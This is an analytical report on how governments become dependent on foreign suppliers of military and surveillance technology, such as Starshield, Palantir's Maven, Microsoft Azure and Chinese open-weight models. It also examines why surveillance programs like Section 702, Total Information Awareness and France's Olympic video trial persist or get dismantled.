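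The limit lasted ten days and returned in November, as Zoria (2026) reported in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine’s Starshield links*. According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed a technical issue. Bellini (2026) reported in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* that US senators demanded to know who had ordered the limit. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, Myronyshena (2026) cited two Ukrainian military sources who said the limit was still in force over Russian-occupied territory on November 27 and was causing heavy drone losses and canceled missions there.

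Civilians also suffered as a result. Zelensky said in mid-November that Russian drones were hitting electrical substations because interceptors could not keep up with them. Cook reported that Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month, a twelvefold increase since August.

Ukraine's government could neither restore the service nor establish who had restricted it. The United States provides Starshield to Ukraine, so Ukraine probably has a weaker claim to the service than a paying customer would, though a paying customer would be just as exposed technically. Replacing the link means redesigning the drones that use it. One Ukrainian manufacturer began to rethink its air-launched interceptors, and its spokesman pointed to interest in the European satellite operator Eutelsat, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker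 rethink air-launched interceptors*.

### Could anyone switch off NATO's Maven?

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 for the headquarters that run its operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from the NATO agency that signed the deal, called it one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history. NATO took six months to go from stating the requirement to buying the software. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that NATO did not disclose the price.

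By August 2025, NATO was training exercise staff on Maven Smart System and preparing to use it in its largest exercises, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). In June 2026, NATO declared that it had reached full technical operational capability. The alliance is therefore starting to form the same habits that make Maven hard to give up in the United States.

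After the Starshield slowdown, Palantir tried to reassure its European customers. Louis Mosley, who runs its UK and European business, said in Gray (2026), *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off, and that customers can operate it without Palantir's staff.

Mosley may well be right about software that NATO runs on its own servers, though no independent test of the claim seems to be public. Palantir could also leave Maven running but withhold security fixes and new versions, either by its own choice or because the US government restricted exports. Maven would work at first, then fall behind as sensors and data formats changed. NATO would probably have months to find a replacement, which is far better than Ukraine's position when Starshield slowed overnight.

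No single parliament can end NATO's contract, because a NATO agency signed it for the whole alliance. A national parliament can only keep Maven out of its own forces, and Germany and France have not adopted it for theirs. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that the customer decides whether Palantir's employees take part, and that they would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. His reply addresses which people would have access, but with a German supplier, the company itself would also be subject to German law.

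### Britain signed and Switzerland hesitated

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025, and the company promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country as part of it. The ministry then awarded Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without a competition. Members of Parliament objected to the lack of competition and to relying on an American company for sensitive work. Ministers answered that the data would stay under British control.

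A ministry that keeps all its files can still lose a foreign supplier's software that makes them useful, along with the definitions built into it. Parliament can question ministers about the contract, but its committees cannot compel witnesses who are abroad.

A contract can at least include a break clause, which sets a date when the government can leave without a dispute over compensation, though it still needs a replacement ready by then. On October 1, 2026, protesters in London urged the British government to use the break clause in Palantir's contract with the National Health Service, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

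Swiss army staff were more skeptical of Palantir. In an internal assessment, findings from which the Swiss magazine Republik published in December 2025, they warned that US authorities might gain access to sensitive data and that the army could come to depend on Palantir's specialists. They recommended considering alternatives. Palantir disputed the findings.

Such worries rest partly on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities, with the proper legal order, require cloud and communications companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. The risk is small if an army runs the software on its own servers and the company cannot reach them, because the company has no data to hand over. It is larger if the company hosts the data or maintains the system remotely. It was also easier for Switzerland to be cautious because its army had not yet built its work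 around the software.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

Unit 8200 is Israel's military signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. The unit began moving intelligence material to Microsoft's Azure cloud after its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021. It built a system there that collected, replayed and analyzed the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. People in the unit summed up its ambition as "a million calls an hour", according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried The Guardian's reporting.

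The Guardian revealed the system on August 6, 2025, in an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms of service prohibit this type of use. Employees and investors were also pressing the company over its work for Israel's military.

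On September 25, Microsoft told employees that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers never opened the customer's files because the company's privacy commitments forbid it. They examined Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, and found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

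By then the data seems to have been gone for weeks. A Dutch data center had held as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls. Sources familiar with the transfer told The Guardian that the unit moved them out of the country in early August, within days of the first article. A transfer of that size would take about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's questions, so this is unconfirmed.

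According to Lawfare, Israeli officials told local media that the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data, and they denied that the cutoff did any damage. The officials had an interest in playing down the loss. Even if the unit had saved every recording, it would have had to rebuild whatever depended on Azure's own storage and AI tools. Nobody has published how long that took or whether the surveillance paused.

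Without a court order, Microsoft blocked the unit from using particular services on Microsoft's servers. But it could not see the misuse for itself, and seven weeks passed between the first article and the cutoff. It also could not delete copies that were already off its servers. A faster cutoff might have stopped the data from leaving, but a cloud company that froze customers' files because of a newspaper article would frighten every other government that rents its servers.

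The cutoff was also narrow. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied other products to the defense ministry, including for military purposes. A foreign company imposed this restriction on use, so it doesn't count as democratic rollback. Neither Israel's parliament nor its courts decided that the surveillance should stop, and Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank had no vote in the matter.

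### Chinese models that nobody can switch off

The developer of an open-weight model cannot remotely disable a downloaded copy or read what users type into it. Anyone who downloads the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on their own computers, offline if necessary.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, nevertheless warned on November 20, 2026 that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models of this kind. They had begun investigating in April, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The investigation dealt with private companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. A defense contractor that used the same models would face similar switching costs.

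The report by Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opens with the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that their equipment endangered American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report warns that removing Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

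The chairmen are less definite in their own foreword. They write that removing entrenched technology takes years, but that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Months is also closer to what happened with Claude. The harder job may be finding the models, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. An agency that keeps a list of every model it runs could probably replace one in months, but without a list, the search could plausibly take years.

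Downloading the weights also leaves most of the work of switching models. Staff would still have to do the rewriting and security approval that Claude's removal required, and repeat any extra training they gave the old model. Users would keep the version they downloaded, but it would become outdated and they might not get the next one. The foreword notes that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

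Open weights could still protect a country that rents its main model from abroad. A defense ministry could keep a tested open-weight model on its own servers, ready to take over if the foreign supplier withdrew. The ministry could choose a non-Chinese model, but the committees found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete at the price and performance the market wants. They also warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A ministry would have to weigh the benefit of a model that no one can take away against the possibility that it has a hidden flaw.

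### Why governments buy abroad anyway

Many of Europe's military planners would prefer a system of their own, but in late 2026 they had none that matched Maven. NATO's top commander, the US general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had yet to find anything that combined such diverse data as flexibly. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post in November described how three countries hoped to catch up.

| Country | Plan | Target |
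|---|---|---|
| France | Its own platform, Arcadia, from several suppliers | Ready for use in the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany | A German or other European platform, with Palantir not on the shortlist | Deployment from 2027 |
| Netherlands | A European replacement for the Palantir software it uses now | Within two years |

These are targets, and military software often arrives late. An army that expects to fight within that time has a strong reason to buy what already works. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. Karp has a commercial interest in this argument, but a government that gives up a working system also risks its soldiers' lives.

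Sharing a platform has its own military value. US commands already use Maven, so an ally that also uses it can join a combined operation with less translation between systems. Countries that expect to fight alongside the United States benefit most from this, but they also lose the most if the United States stops cooperating with them.

Cost also favors the foreign product, especially for small countries. Suppose a platform costs €500 million to develop, however many people use it. With 100,000 users, the development cost is €5,000 per user. A country that built its own for 5,000 users would pay €100,000 per user. European countries could share the cost, but each would then depend on the others to keep paying and to agree on what the software should do. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said that Europe has plenty of knowledge in this field but it is "very fragmented".

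Germany seems willing to accept a weaker product in return for control of its data. A person familiar with its plans told Reuters that the shortlisted systems would not match Palantir's but should achieve about 80% of what the military needs within a year. Germany gives up little if the missing capabilities are mostly conveniences, but if they include the connection to NATO's headquarters, German units will need a link to Maven anyway, and Palantir will influence how well that link works.

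## Why do surveillance systems outlast the reasons given for them?

A government can keep a surveillance system running long after the emergency that justified it, even when it owns the system outright and no foreign company is involved. One common cause is function creep, the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond the original one. Moscow's metro introduced a face recognition payment system, Sfera, to make paying easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022, police had detained 141 residents for protesting after Sfera identified them. Systems in democracies usually spread in milder ways, but for some of the same reasons.

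### How a temporary system finds permanent work

Suppose a city puts up 200 cameras for a one-week summit and stores the footage. A month later, a detective looking for a burglar's van finds it in the recordings. Then the transport department asks for traffic counts, and a lawyer asks for footage of a crash. The summit is over, but the city has already paid for the cameras, and each extra use costs almost nothing. Several people now have a reason to object if anyone takes the cameras down.

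Stored data can gain value with age. A record of where a van was parked last March is of no interest today, but police will want it if the van's owner becomes a suspect next year. An agency can use this argument to keep any record about anyone.

Linking databases multiplies their uses. Five databases make ten pairs, and ten make 45. Each pair may let officials answer a question they couldn't answer with either database alone, such as which people on a housing register own a car that was near a protest. Officials who come to rely on one database then have a reason to defend the others linked to it.

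Secrecy makes a surveillance program's failures hard to see. Agencies have good reason to hide their methods from the people they watch, but the same secrecy keeps outsiders from learning what a program costs or how often it makes mistakes. It can also keep a program out of court. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702, a major surveillance power, because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, information that only the government had.

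The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. When a surveillance program comes up for renewal, the agency has reason to lobby because it may lose a tool its staff use every day, and a supplier has reason to lobby because it may lose a contract. Millions of other people each lose a little privacy to the program, and most never find out. Legislators also depend on the agency to tell them what would happen without the program. Renewal becomes less likely when the program threatens people who are already organized, such as a political party.

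AI makes old data cheaper to analyze, which gives agencies more reason to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency holds a million hours of recorded calls. An analyst who listens for 1,600 hours a year would need 625 years to hear them all, which would cost $62.5 million at $100,000 a year. At 20 cents an hour, software could transcribe them all for $200,000, and a language model could then search the text. A legislature that let the agency store those calls may have counted on the shortage of analysts to limit how the agency used them.

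### Section 702 and its expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the power, whereas without the clause opponents would need a majority to repeal it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good test of how sunset clauses work, because Congress has attached a new sunset date to every renewal.

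Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the rules for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' communications without a warrant.

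Section 702 grew out of an emergency program. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that after the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration went outside the existing law to intercept international communications in which it believed one party had ties to a terrorist group. The program came to light in 2005. In May 2007 the surveillance court required its approval for each target, and in August Congress passed a law that removed this requirement for 180 days. Section 702, enacted in 2008, covers foreign intelligence in general, and Congress extended it to the international drug trade in 2024.

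| Date | What Congress did | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created Section 702 | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged | End of 2017 |
| December 2017 | Extended it briefly in a spending bill | January 19, 2018 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it with new rules on searches | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it briefly in the annual defense act | April 19, 2024 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it with tighter search rules but wider reach | April 20, 2026 |
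| April 17, 2026 | Extended it briefly | April 30, 2026 |
| April 30, 2026 | Extended it briefly again | June 12, 2026 |
| June 11, 2026 | The House rejected another extension | None: the power lapsed on June 12 |

In April 2026, Republican defections in the House blocked five-year and 18-month renewals of Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). Opposition then grew because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of the program, compared giving Pulte this power to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". The last extension failed 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans against and only seven Democrats in favor, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

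The surveillance continued anyway because the law contains a transition clause that keeps existing court orders and instructions to companies in force until they expire. The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, about a month before the April deadline, so by the Brennan Center's calculation the agencies can go on collecting until March 17, 2027. Himes told Roll Call that nobody had tested this theory in court. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) cites a close precedent from 2008, when the surveillance court held that companies had to keep obeying instructions issued under the temporary 2007 law even after that law expired.

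An agency that gets its yearly approval just before a sunset date can thus continue surveillance for almost a year after that date. The clause avoids a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also delays any evidence of what the country would lose without the surveillance. Defenders of Section 702 had warned for years that a lapse would be dangerous, and the lapse of June 2026 could not show whether they were right.

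Once the approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly prepare 350,000 applications. In June, two Republican committee chairmen in the Senate urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would return the surveillance to the president's own authority, under which it began in 2001.

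Supporters of renewal would rather act before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which usually has to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Himes wanted Congress to finish in 2026 because otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). By November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include the renewal.

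Earlier deadlines gave critics a chance to bargain and did force changes. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches, some of them about protesters, journalists and campaign donors, according to the encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The 2024 renewal wrote stricter approval rules into law. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), in testimony for the Brennan Center, objected that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The deadlines also gave the agencies a chance to bargain, and the 2024 renewal let the government demand help from many more kinds of companies.

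### What survived Total Information Awareness

Congress went further in 2003, when it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started the program after the September 11 attacks to search travel bookings, card payments and many other records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran it. Public alarm grew in late 2002, and the Pentagon renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness the next year.

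Congress first restricted the program in February 2003. In that September's defense spending act, it ended the program's funding and closed DARPA's Information Awareness Office, but made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which a classified annex described. The government could deploy these tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

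In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that major parts of the program had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. The central prototype, which was meant to join the tools into one system, was renamed "Basketball". Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts work through possible plots together, was renamed "Topsail". Some of the same contractors kept working on them. Research into protecting privacy reportedly did not continue after the move.

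Congress stopped an openly planned system for searching Americans' records while it was still a prototype, before police or analysts depended on it. But the funding ban covered only domestic use, and Congress moved the remaining research out of public view. Because the annex was classified, voters could not check whether whoever took over the research respected the limits. An agency that loses a program's name and office can keep its software, staff and ideas, so a funding ban has to cover the function wherever it moves, and someone outside the agency has to be able to inspect what remains.

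### France's Olympic trial

In 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, the French Parliament authorized a trial of algorithmic video surveillance. The software analyzed images from cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events to detect things such as abandoned bags or sudden crowd movements. The law did not allow facial recognition. The trial was to end on March 31, 2025, more than six months after the Games.

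France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the trial with several reservations in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*. One reservation required officials to end any authorization as soon as the conditions for it were no longer met.

The trial did not settle whether the software was worth having. A report by the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, but identified several arguments for an extension. More testing is a reasonable response to poor data, but Parliament had never said what result would count as failure, so even unclear results supported keeping the system a little longer.

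The French Parliament added an extension of the surveillance authorization to a law on transport security. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital-rights group, noted that the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on April 24, 2025, because it was not even indirectly linked to the original bill. The first authorization had already expired in March. The Council had objected to the choice of bill, not to the surveillance, so the government only needed to put the extension in a related bill.

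The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics included an extension of the surveillance trial. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), proposed on behalf of the Socialists, would have deleted the extension. *Amendement n° CL44* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues) would have confined the trial to February 1–17, 2030, around the Games. Both amendments failed. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued that the first trial had been too short but that an experiment should not go on forever. The speaker acknowledged that the extended trial would still end before the Games for which the bill was written. The extension seems to have taken effect, since amendments from 2026 treat 2027 as the existing end date.

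The next proposal came within months. In May 2026, senators debated an article in a public-order bill that would prolong the trial and widen its scope, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the government proposed an amendment to restore that article and extend the trial to December 31, 2030. In its explanation, the government said this version strictly kept the existing purposes, but the amendment would still turn a trial of less than two years into one of more than seven.

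Some surveillance may begin without any of these votes. During the debate on the 2030 Games, an opponent said that some cities had already bought such software for uses the law did not allow, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025). If so, an expiry date does little to limit surveillance unless someone also checks what software the cities are running.

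### A comparison of six systems

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in countries ranging from democracies to dictatorships. Besides Moscow's Sfera, they studied Flock's license-plate readers in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck for detecting welfare fraud, Israel's Lavender for identifying targets in Gaza, and the police platform China uses in Xinjiang. They followed each through ten stages of its life:

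- the original idea
- the public justification
- procurement
- design
- integration with other systems
- testing
- launch
- oversight
- safeguards
- the system's current state

Sania and colleagues had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ strongly between types of government, but found no clear division. Centralized systems can escape control because few people outside the executive can veto them. Fragmented systems spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable for the whole system. In Flock's network of license plate readers, for example, the customers, including police, businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data they collect, and the company cannot detect when a user abuses the system. Police have to log a reason for each search, but often write something too vague to audit. Dismantling the whole network would take thousands of separate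 decisions, which Sania and colleagues conclude helps entrench it.

Amsterdam formally dismantled SlimmeCheck after bias audits, the only confirmed dismantling among the six systems. Israel has reportedly stopped using Lavender, but this is unconfirmed. The other four were still expanding. It helped that a single city government built SlimmeCheck itself, ran a pilot and published the results. Developers found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch citizens. City officials could therefore see the fault and had the authority to act on it before the system became part of routine work.

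The comparison can suggest causes of entrenchment, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers chose systems with enough public information in English and relied on public sources, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. They also looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices for later research. The dismantling of one of the six systems therefore doesn't show how often such efforts succeed. The finding about fragmentation is based mainly on Flock. Many cities have since dropped the company, which shows that a fragmented network can also shrink one customer at a time.

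### Is repeated renewal a sign of lock-in or of support?

Legislators also renew programs because they work. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes Section 702 as having saved lives. In 2014 an independent federal oversight board with access to classified records found the program valuable. The same board had found little value in the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which suggests that it did not simply approve whatever the agencies wanted.

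The 2024 renewal also had broad support. *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* says that 147 House Democrats, or 71% of the party's members there, voted for it, and that it made more than 50 reforms. Supporters also have a legal argument against requiring a warrant. CSIS's *Section 702* compares the FBI's searches to reading a suspect's tax return, which the government already holds lawfully, and notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that an FBI search of this kind is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

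Members of Congress can support the program without supporting every part of it. In April 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed on a 212 to 212 tie, days before the renewal became law. Himes's wish to finish before January suggests that the next House might keep the surveillance of foreigners but restrict the searches. Separate votes on each part would show what a majority wants much more clearly than a vote on a defense bill that also pays for the armed forces.

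The usual measure of usefulness has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how much would be lost without the power. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, by the government's own figures, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Suppose that 60 out of 100 items draw on it, but that other sources would have supplied the same facts for 45 of them. Without Section 702, the president would lose the other 15. Those 15 might include a warning of an attack, so a reviewer would have to judge their importance as well as count them. The reviewer would need to have access to the secret files and no stake in the result.

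A sign of lock-in rather than usefulness would be officials keeping a system after an outside review found that a cheaper or less intrusive method did the job, and giving the difficulty of leaving as their reason. For the French trial, Parliament could set a minimum standard in advance, such as the share of alerts that must be correct, and see whether the government accepts the result. For Section 702, the best evidence may come if Congress lets March 2027 pass without renewing it. The agencies would then have to decide which of their roughly 350,000 targets are worth an individual application to the court. Some useful targets would not meet the legal standard, so a reviewer would also have to examine what the agencies missed.

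## When have democracies dismantled such systems, and what made it possible?

In 2019, the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out much of the surveillance under Section 702, ended another large program that collected records of Americans' phone calls. It did so after a leak, a lawsuit, a new law and years of disappointing results. Other governments have destroyed an identity database and stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud, and the Pentagon canceled a program after spending about $18 billion on it. These cases show that rollback can succeed, though most were incomplete.

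The table compares seven cases. The years run from the law, contract or first use that launched a system to its removal or restriction.

| System | Kind of rollback | Who ordered it | Years | Data deleted | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone-record collection | Restricted, then function withdrawn | Congress in 2015, the NSA itself in 2019 | 2001–2019 | All records collected under the 2015 law | Other surveillance powers and purchases of commercial data |
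| UK National Identity Register | Dismantled | Parliament, after a change of government | 2006–2011 | The whole register | A digital ID plan in 2025, dropped in 2026 |
| SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system | Function withdrawn | A district court | 2014–2020 | Unclear | A 2025 law on data sharing against organized crime |
| EU Data Retention Directive | Function withdrawn at EU level only | EU Court of Justice | 2006–2014 | None under the ruling itself | National retention laws |
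| Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg | Restricted in Hesse, withdrawn before use in Hamburg | Federal Constitutional Court | 2017–2023 in Hesse | None ordered | A revised law in Hesse, similar platforms in other states |
| Flock license plate readers | Function withdrawn or supplier replaced | Councils, mayors, sheriffs and police chiefs | Varies by city; most ended in 2026 | Rarely reported | Axon cameras in some cities |
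| Future Combat Systems, US Army | Dismantled before full use | The defense secretary | 2003–2009 | No surveillance database | Some robots, sensors and network parts |

### Who could go to court?

From 2001 the NSA collected records of who called whom, when and for how long, so that analysts could trace a suspect's contacts. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records every day.

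The leak gave opponents of the phone-record program the kind of proof that Amnesty had lacked in its challenge to Section 702. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the NSA had its records. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government cited did not authorize the program.

The legal power was due to expire on June 1, 2015, so Congress had to act anyway. Supporters could also point to little success. President Obama's review group had concluded in 2013 that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks", as the Cato Institute recounts. In June 2015 Congress ended bulk collection and replaced it with a narrower program.

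Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA needed court approval for each target. It could then get the records of the target, the target's contacts and the contacts' own contacts. If a target had phoned 100 people and each of them had phoned 100 others, one approval could reach about 10,000 people. In 2018, the NSA collected 434 million records, including duplicates, under 14 court orders.

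The phone companies also sent records that the NSA had no right to receive. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the new law. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found that errors kept recurring despite considerable effort to fix them, and that the program had cost more than $100 million in three years. According to The New York Times, the program had only twice given the FBI information that the bureau did not already have.

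*Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* says that the program was active when the board began its review, but that by the end the NSA had suspended it and decommissioned the collection equipment. In August 2019 the director of national intelligence confirmed to senators that the NSA had deleted the records. He also asked Congress to make the unused legal power permanent, but Congress let it lapse in March 2020.

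The 2015 law was a democratic rollback because Congress imposed it. In 2019 the NSA chose to drop a tool that was no longer worth the trouble, which is weaker evidence of whether anyone could have forced it to do so. The agency also still had other ways to get data about Americans, and in 2024 it acknowledged buying records of their internet use from commercial brokers.

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined Dutch government records to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it, according to Dutch News' *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The government did not routinely tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so few could have brought a case on their own.

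Dutch law let organizations sue on behalf of a wider group. The plaintiffs in the SyRI case included privacy foundations and the National Clients' Council, which represents people on benefits (The Hague District Court, 2020). The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government had refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk, which made it hard for the judges to accept that the intrusion was justified. The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, as the American Society of International Law reported, and the government did not appeal.

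The government lost little by complying. The newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI's investigations had not uncovered any new fraud.

### Systems that few people depended on

Britain's dismantling of its National Identity Register is the clearest case. Parliament approved the register in 2006 to hold the fingerprints and personal details of everyone with an identity card. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats opposed it. After they formed a coalition in May 2010, they promised to abolish it within 100 days, according to the UK government's *Identity cards are to be scrapped* (2010). The law abolishing it took about seven months.

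It also required the government to cancel all the cards within a month and destroy the register within two, according to the UK government's *ID cards consigned to history*. In February 2011 a minister helped shred the last of about 500 hard drives at an industrial site in Essex. The drives and about 100 backup tapes held the details of 15,000 people, according to the UK government's *ID card database destroyed* (2011). Contractors signed certificates of destruction, and the minister gave copies to Parliament.

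Green (2011), in *Cancellation of the ID card scheme*, put the cost of decommissioning and deletion at £375,000 and the cost of ending or changing contracts at £2.253 million, a total of about £175 per cardholder. The coalition acted when the database, planned to hold millions of people, covered only about 15,000. Cancellation would have cost far more if banks, employers and hospitals had already been using the register to check identities.

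Future Combat Systems shows that an expensive program can end if nobody is using it yet. The US Army launched its main development phase in 2003 to equip brigades with new armored vehicles, drones, robots and sensors linked by one network. The contractors Boeing and SAIC managed the whole program, which was expected to cost more than $160 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in 2009, over the objections of Army leaders, because he thought their design did not reflect what the military had learned from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

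The Army had spent about $18 billion by then, far more than the Pentagon has requested for the Maven Smart System in any single year. But soldiers were fighting both wars with other equipment, so no unit had to change how it worked when the program ended. The Army moved some robots, sensors and network parts into a successor program and dropped much of this equipment within two years.

Gates was secretary under both President Bush and President Obama and made the decision under Obama, so the change of administration may have helped. The decision came from the executive branch, and Congress accepted it by funding what was left. If the Army had already been using the network to plan its battles, Gates would have needed a replacement first.

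### Rulings that governments legislated around

After the Madrid and London bombings, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006. It required member states to make phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. An Irish rights group and thousands of Austrians challenged it. On April 8, 2014, the EU Court of Justice struck it down, finding that it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary.

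An EU directive takes effect through national laws. The judgment removed the duty to have such laws but did not repeal them or order companies to delete anything. In July 2014, Britain's Parliament passed an emergency law, within about a week of its introduction, so that companies would keep storing the records.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states could not require companies to store everyone's communications records in order to fight crime. In 2020 it allowed an exception for real and serious threats to national security, provided the order was limited in time. France's highest administrative court relied on this exception in 2021, and French prime ministers have repeatedly renewed the retention order by decree. A time limit offers little protection if the government can keep renewing the order, unless a court seriously examines whether the threat still exists.

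In Germany, by contrast, the Constitutional Court voided the national retention law in 2010 and ordered the companies to delete the data immediately. Parliament passed a narrower law in 2015, but the regulator stopped enforcing it in 2017 after another court ruling. Germany's police managed for years without general retention, which suggests it was less necessary than its supporters claimed. In 2025 the new governing coalition nevertheless agreed to bring back a three-month version for internet addresses.

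The Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling on police data analysis also led to new legislation. The court explained in detail what was wrong with the laws in Hesse and Hamburg. This protected people from the broadest searches, but lawmakers could also use the explanation to write a version that might survive a legal challenge. Hesse passed a revised law in the summer of 2023, and its police went on using hessenDATA. Bavaria authorized a similar Palantir platform in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did so in 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, the German group behind the original case, has challenged the Bavarian law too.

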